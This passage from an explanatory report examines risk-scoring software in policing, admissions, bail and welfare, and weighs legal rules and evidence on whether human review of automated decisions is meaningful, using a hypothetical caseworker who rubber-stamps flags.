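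Killings give a closer approximation. Current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, the software had rated 55 of the women (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. However, VioGén estimated the risk of repeated violence in general, not of murder.

That 56% can make the scores look useless, but the low levels also contain most of the women. The Living Library, which reproduces part of the New York Times report, puts 83% of the 92,000 active cases in the group facing little risk. If the same proportion applied when the 98 women died, women at the higher levels were about four times as likely to be killed:

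(44% / 17%) / (56% / 83%) ≈ 3.8

The software can separate groups with different risks and still miss most of the women who are killed. Killings are also rare, at roughly one for every 3,400 women in the system, so almost no woman at any risk level is killed. Police can't guard every woman as closely as they guard an extreme case, but a phone call from an officer who knows the case takes far fewer resources than guarding her.

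The comparison also has a selective labels problem. Police protect women with high ratings, so if nobody attacks them, either the software exaggerated the risk or the protection worked. Effective protection would make the high ratings look less accurate than they were. Martínez, García and colleagues say in *Policía predictiva* that the scarce data suggest VioGén reduces repeated violence, but that outside researchers can't check the algorithm properly because the ministry releases so little information. The Markup reported that most of the favourable research came from people who worked on the tool with the government. The ministry also declined to approve an internal audit that Eticas offered in 2018 to do for free, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

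### What VioGén-2 changed

Police have used a new version, VioGén-2, since October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). New rules from the end of June 2025 abolish the "negligible" risk level, leaving four, according to a summary by the trade union CCOO. The rules also provide for alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could turn lethal, and for special procedures where children are at risk or the attacker has abused other women. *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, in El Periódico de Ceuta, reports that the interior ministry has also revised the algorithms to make them more precise.

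Removing the "negligible" label may stop an officer or judge from reading it as a finding that a woman is safe, when about one in 12 women with that label later reported harm. However, it doesn't improve the ranking of cases, and it gives the police more work. They were already monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, up 22% in a year, and a higher minimum level will help little if each woman gets less of an officer's time.

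### Two scores for the same college applicant

Even a system without bugs can give one person two defensible scores. Lee and colleagues used this fact in an experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers read 19,545 real applications during the 2022 admissions cycle. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. Both used the same method, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

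For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw, to test whether an arbitrary difference between models changes who gets in. The officers didn't see the other model's score or any warning that the model was uncertain, so the experiment can't show whether such a warning would help.

Lee and colleagues conclude that, on average, admissions officers' decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw. When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically led to acceptance or rejection.

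The conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points, the upper end of the interval, would raise their chances by about a quarter.

The paper's breakdown by the size of the disagreement also seems to reverse the signs for applicants whom the first model rated higher. For example, where that model's score was three steps above the other's, 5.3% of applicants got in if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, but the paper lists this as a negative effect. With the signs corrected, the published rates imply that among applicants whose scores differed by two to six steps, about 4.2% got in with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Still, the effect doesn't grow steadily with the size of the disagreement, and it reverses at five steps,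 so the corrected figures leave the question largely open.

### When overrides help

Independent information is the best-supported condition for useful human vetting, but having it isn't enough. The Allegheny screeners could correct a false history because they could see the real one on another screen. The better bail judges also used facts that the software lacked, but weaker judges read the same reports and made worse choices. Angelova and colleagues cite other studies with similarly mixed results. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

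Feedback could plausibly improve judges' decisions, but these studies barely test whether it does. Bail judges see outcomes only for the people they release, which could teach a judge to detain more people without teaching her whom to detain. The weaker judges' reactions to unrelated violent cases fit this explanation, as does the finding that experience made no difference. To give judges useful feedback, a court would have to show them their results over hundreds of cases, alongside the results of colleagues who saw similar defendants.

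Public pressure is a poor substitute for holding officials accountable for their accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In the laboratory, people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors, but voters are more likely to hear about one released defendant who commits a murder than about a judge's accuracy.

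Discretion matters too, and it depends on more than a rule that permits overrides, because a manager may reverse an official's decision. Allegheny's screeners left about a third of "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports a very different response among US immigration officers, whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. They became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, although it now made many more of them. Their supervisors then became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release people.

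In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge gets when a decision goes wrong. This may be one reason the admissions officers, who saw a score with no recommended action, reacted so little.

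The studies conflict most on whether experienced staff should make the final decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend giving them the autonomy to overrule the software, while Angelova and colleagues estimate that most of the judges they studied would do better to follow it. Part of the disagreement arises because the Allegheny study tested whether people can correct a broken score, while the bail study tested whether they can improve on one that works as intended. A screener could be excellent at noticing a missing family history and still be worse than a working model at predicting which child will come to harm.

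## What the law requires of human review, and whether it works

Many laws let software sort people only if a person takes part in the decision. The protection this gives depends on what counts as taking part.

Suppose Joan Mercer's benefit agency sends its flags to a caseworker called Martin. He has completed a training course and may reject any flag, but his screen shows only the two income figures, and each payment stops as soon as he confirms the flag. He confirms all 200 flags in his queue in 20 minutes, and the agency logs them as 200 human decisions. If the flags are as unreliable as those in the million-claimant example, about 138 of the 200 people are entitled to their money.

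### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fixed rules and data matching as well as machine learning. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. (The CJEU is the EU's highest court.)

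SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that the lenders made the loan decisions.

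The court rejected that last argument and ruled that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it would not have made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. A German court had already found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

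If Joan's agency were in an EU country, a court could test Martin's work like this:

| Question under Article 22 | Answer in Martin's case |
|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | Yes, the agency stops her benefit |
| Does it have a legal or similarly significant effect? | Yes, she loses money the law entitles her to |
| Does it rest solely on automated processing? | Almost certainly, because Martin adds nothing to the match |
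| Does an exception apply? | Possibly, if national law authorises such decisions |
| Are there safeguards? | There must be, including a way to get a human to step in |

The third answer relies partly on European regulators' guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Joan's lawyer could also use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the flag was itself the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Martin's log would therefore be important evidence, although the six seconds per file and the missing payslips are stronger evidence than the 200 confirmations. The court didn't define "almost all cases", and the case involved two separate companies, so it is less certain that the ruling applies to a reviewer inside one agency.

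The fourth question could decide the case. Article 22 is a ban in principle, but it exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A public agency will usually look for a law that authorises its decision. The court held that such a law must include measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. But the human intervention can come after the decision. Under a law that met these requirements, the agency could remove Martin from the process, stop Joan's benefit automatically and offer her a review while she falls behind on her rent.

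Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from a general ban on automated decisions to make them easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the national governments appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations come next. The existing article applies in the meantime.

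### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, including decisions on benefits, the screening of job applicants and some police work. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how courts could enforce oversight promises, says the law requires that a human be able to override the system, rather than that a human be present.

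Martin could pass much of this test, since he has the training and is allowed to reject any flag. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no general requirement that the overseer consult evidence from outside the system. A regulator could argue that six seconds is too short for effective oversight, but would have to rely on the Act's general wording.

Joan's flag may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that compares two income figures probably doesn't count as AI under that definition. Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's travel match probably wouldn't have counted either, even if they had taken place in the EU after the Act began to apply.

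The Act is stricter about face recognition that identifies people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, it does not expressly require either reviewer to find out where the suspect was.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real. This overlooks Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies. But people harmed by AI did lose another possible legal route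 in February 2025, when the Commission withdrew a proposed liability directive that would have addressed the difficulty of proving what an AI system did.

### Britain's 2025 rewrite

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules that came into force in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Martin's clicks would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement, especially under the ICO's draft guidance.

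Failing the test now matters less, because an organisation no longer generally needs one of the old exceptions to make a significant decision automatically. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A stricter ban remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Joan's wages aren't sensitive in this sense, so her agency could stop her benefit without a human reviewing the decision first.

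The agency still has a reason to call Martin's clicks human decisions, because it then avoids even these safeguards. HMRC described its manual child benefit suspensions as human decisions. An organisation is usually the first to judge whether its own human involvement is meaningful, and a claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her is unlikely to dispute that judgment. The Act allows ministers to define in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could fill this gap without a new statute.

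### American rules, from 1988 to "No Robo Bosses"

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about people, but the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 comes closer to requiring real vetting than either Article 14 or Article 22. It covers many of the data matches that agencies use to check federal benefits. An agency may not stop or reduce a payment because of such a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given her time to respond, which is 30 days by default.

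If the match concerns income, the agency must verify the amount, whether the person had access to the money, and when she had it. A similar timing requirement in Australia would have ruled out Robodebt's averages. Martin would fail at the first step because he verifies nothing. But the Act exempts some tax and law enforcement matches, and an agency's data board can waive verification for certain benefit records that it considers highly reliable.

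Other federal rules apply to particular sectors. An employer that buys a background report must give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it. A Medicare Advantage insurer must have a doctor or another suitable professional review a refusal based on medical necessity. Families may still doubt who made the decision, as the dispute over nH Predict shows. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide trained human oversight, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

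California's privacy regulator has gone further in defining human involvement. From January 2027, a business can count a significant decision as human only if someone involved understands the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If Martin worked for a lender covered by this rule, his authority to change decisions would not be enough to make them count as human, because he looks only at the software's output.

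California's legislature also passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of its 2026 session. The bill would bar employers from disciplining or firing workers solely because of an automated system's output. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), it had gone to Governor Gavin Newsom by 3 September and would apply from 1 July 2027 if signed. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 (Marr, *Punching In*, 2026).

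According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill also requires employers who "primarily" rely on software to have a human reviewer investigate independently and gather supporting information, such as personnel files, examples of the person's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. Workers could find out that software played a part and ask for the data behind the decision, according to an article reproduced in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

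A manager who confirmed dismissals at Martin's speed would plainly break these rules, but a more careful employer could find ways around them. Another California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version in which the duty to investigate applied whenever the output assisted a decision. Under the later, narrower wording, an employer can say that the score was only one of several factors. The supporting evidence may not be independent, since a supervisor's evaluation might repeat the productivity score. And a reviewer who has to compile support for a dismissal may not look for the hospital letter that explains why someone's output fell in March.

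### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents, mostly laws and bills. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He first argues that most people can't do what these policies expect. Agencies buy software because it is supposed to predict better than their staff, then ask those staff to spot its bad predictions. He argues that judging someone else's prediction is often harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

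Green's second argument is that a legal promise of human oversight makes a poor system look safe enough to use, which would be a problem even if some reviewers did well. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it still has the flaws that worried the court.

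Oversight also gives institutions someone to blame. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face match, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green agrees that the investigation was poor, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system. Joan's agency could similarly discipline Martin for a wrong decision even though his managers designed his screen and gave him 200 flags.

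Some newer evidence supports Green's first argument. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse with the software than without it.

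But the argument is too broad, because much of the evidence comes from people who had little or no information beyond what the software used. Green himself mentions that Allegheny's call screeners, who could look up the families' real histories, corrected many wrong scores. HMRC's payroll check in the pilot worked for a similar reason. These cases show that human review can be useful when reviewers have the right source of evidence, though not that it is a reliable safeguard in general.

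*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to this kind of criticism by examining when oversight is effective. It proposes judging oversight mainly by how much it reduces risk. This is a fairer test than overall accuracy if some errors do more harm than others.

The blame problem is also easier to fix than Green's argument implies. The GDPR and the AI Act place their duties on organisations, so a regulator can pursue Martin's agency instead of Martin. That won't stop his manager from disciplining him, but it gives the manager a reason to shorten the queue.

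### Making agencies prove it first

Green wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it. Agencies would first have to show that the system's purpose isn't one the law should forbid, that the software is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual judgment. If the software is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment, Green would leave it entirely to people. If the software is reliable and the decision needs little judgment, he would rely mainly on the software. In mixed cases, he would have people decide alone unless rigorous studies show that the software improves their decisions.

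Agencies would also have to test the reviewers. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, then with the staff who will do the job, and monitoring after launch. Martin's agency could run a very simple test by giving him 50 flags it already knew to be wrong. He would confirm all 50, so the plan would fail the test before Joan lost anything.

The second stage is public approval. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans and answer public comments.

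One objection is that the burden of proof falls only on the new system. Nobody requires bail judges to prove that they predict misconduct accurately, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the software. If approval takes two years, human errors will continue to harm people in the meantime. A fairer rule would require the agency to compare the new system with its current process on the same cases.

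A public body could have approved HMRC's scheme on reasonable evidence from the pilot, but HMRC then moved the payroll check in the rollout. To prevent this, approval would have to cover the whole process and lapse if the agency changed who checks a flag, what evidence they use or at what stage they check it.

Public review also needs people who are able and willing to read the documents. Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, but *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors and researchers found them either too thin to be useful or too technical for citizens. Rotterdam's auditors said it wasn't clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues then worked with eight municipal staff, campaigners and ombudsmen to map one city's benefit eligibility software. The participants identified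 hazards they could not have seen from the register alone, such as wrongful decisions that people could not contest.

Filling in the registers still had some value inside government because it made organisations take stock of their systems and risks. But the registers are weaker than Green's proposal because publication doesn't let readers block a system. Auditors and ombudsmen may be better first readers than the general public, especially if a council has to answer their objections before it votes.

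### Should governments stop profiling people?

On 11 June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling in high-stakes areas such as policing, migration and welfare (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). Amnesty argues that the data reflects existing discrimination, that developers use poor proxies for behaviour they can't measure, and that nobody can accurately predict whether an individual will commit a crime. It also says that people can't challenge systems they don't understand. Sweden suspended one profiling system in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups for benefit fraud checks.

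Better vetting wouldn't fully answer these objections, because even if a careful caseworker clears every innocent person, the software may have sent most of the investigations to the same neighbourhoods.

Governments reply that profiling is a cost-effective way to fight crime and fraud. Officials who choose whom to investigate without software are not neutral either. Dutch investigators, for example, suspected hundreds of Eindhoven families as a group. A welfare agency could treat groups equally by choosing people at random, but random checks find very little when few people are ineligible. The next table again uses the example of a million claimants, 1% of whom are ineligible, and an agency with enough staff to investigate 28,800.

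| How the agency chooses people | Ineligible people found | Eligible people investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Software from the earlier example | 9,000 | 19,800 |
| Weak software, twice as good as chance | 576 | 28,224 |
| At random | 288 | 28,512 |

Replacing the first system with random checks would be expensive and would mean investigating thousands more innocent people. Replacing the weak system would lose only 288 correct findings, which many people would accept in order to end the unequal targeting. An agency therefore can't defend profiling just by saying that it is more accurate than random selection.

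Some of the best evidence that automated systems save money, HMRC's estimated £60 million in savings, also comes from data matching rather than from predicting who might cheat. A ban on risk profiling could leave such matching legal. It would also leave Robodebt's method legal, because that method applied a fixed rule that used an average and did not profile anyone.

The case for a ban is strongest for predictions about what a person will do, because they are often inaccurate and the person can't disprove them with a document. But even if accurate prediction is impossible, as Amnesty claims, a rough ranking may still be useful. Spain's VioGén system also predicts violence, and police use the result to decide which women need protection. Anyone proposing a ban broad enough to cover VioGén would have to explain how police should allocate officers instead.

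### What an enforceable vetting duty would specify

Inspectors would struggle to check whether human review is "meaningful", so a legislature could instead require specific things that they can find in a file, a staffing plan or a log.

| Requirement | What Joan's agency would do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent source before action | Check her payslips or payroll records | Supported by field studies and official recounts |
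| Notice before loss | Write to her and wait before stopping payment | Partly supported by official recounts |
| Reasons shown to the reviewer | Show which figures differ and what could explain it | Mixed results in experiments |
| Time per case | Limit each reviewer's queue | Proposal, with indirect support |
| Power to stop | Let the reviewer close a case without a penalty | Necessary, but not enough alone |
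| Logged overrides | Record each decision and the evidence behind it | Proposal, useful mainly for audits |
| Planted test errors | Mix known wrong flags into the queue | Proposal, with indirect support |
| Sampling of unflagged people | Check some claimants at random | Sound statistics, but doesn't improve a review directly |

The independent source deserves the most weight. The rule should exclude records that only repeat the software's input, and it should specify what happens when no independent source exists. For benefits, the safest approach in that case is to let the flag start an enquiry but not justify stopping a payment. Extra evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the weaker bail judges had it and used it badly.

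Notice helps people who can prove their case quickly, as many parents in HMRC's first rollout could probably have done. But letters get lost, so the agency should try a second way of reaching people and not treat a lack of reply as proof. The duty to give notice would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a credible threat to a child.

A minimum time per case is easy to evade, because Martin could open a file and do something else until the time is up. A limit on the queue is better. At 20 minutes each, his 200 flags would take 67 hours, which is more than nine people could work in a day. An agency without enough reviewers would have to raise its threshold or ask for more money. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a payroll check might take two minutes.

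Reviewers should have to log as much explanation for confirming a flag as for rejecting it, because people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer figures when doing so meant extra work. Auditors shouldn't set a target override rate, because the better and weaker bail judges overrode the software about equally often.

Planting known errors among the cases and counting how many a reviewer catches would measure the reviewer more directly, though not very precisely. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The agency would also need a safeguard to ensure that a planted error the reviewer misses doesn't stop a real payment.

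Sampling unflagged people is slower and more expensive when few of them are ineligible. In the million-claimant example, the software misses 1,000 ineligible people among the 971,200 it doesn't flag, so the agency would have to check about 9,700 files to find ten of them. At 20 minutes per file, that would take two people one year. The agency could reduce the burden on innocent claimants by first checking the records it already holds and contacting only people whose records give it a real reason to doubt their eligibility.

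These requirements would have little effect if the agency could ignore them and keep the money. One possible sanction is to make a decision to stop a payment invalid unless the file shows an independent check made beforehand, even if the flag was right. The agency would have to restore the payment and start again. Joan wouldn't need to prove that Martin had spent only six seconds on her case, because the agency would have to produce the payslip he was supposed to look at.
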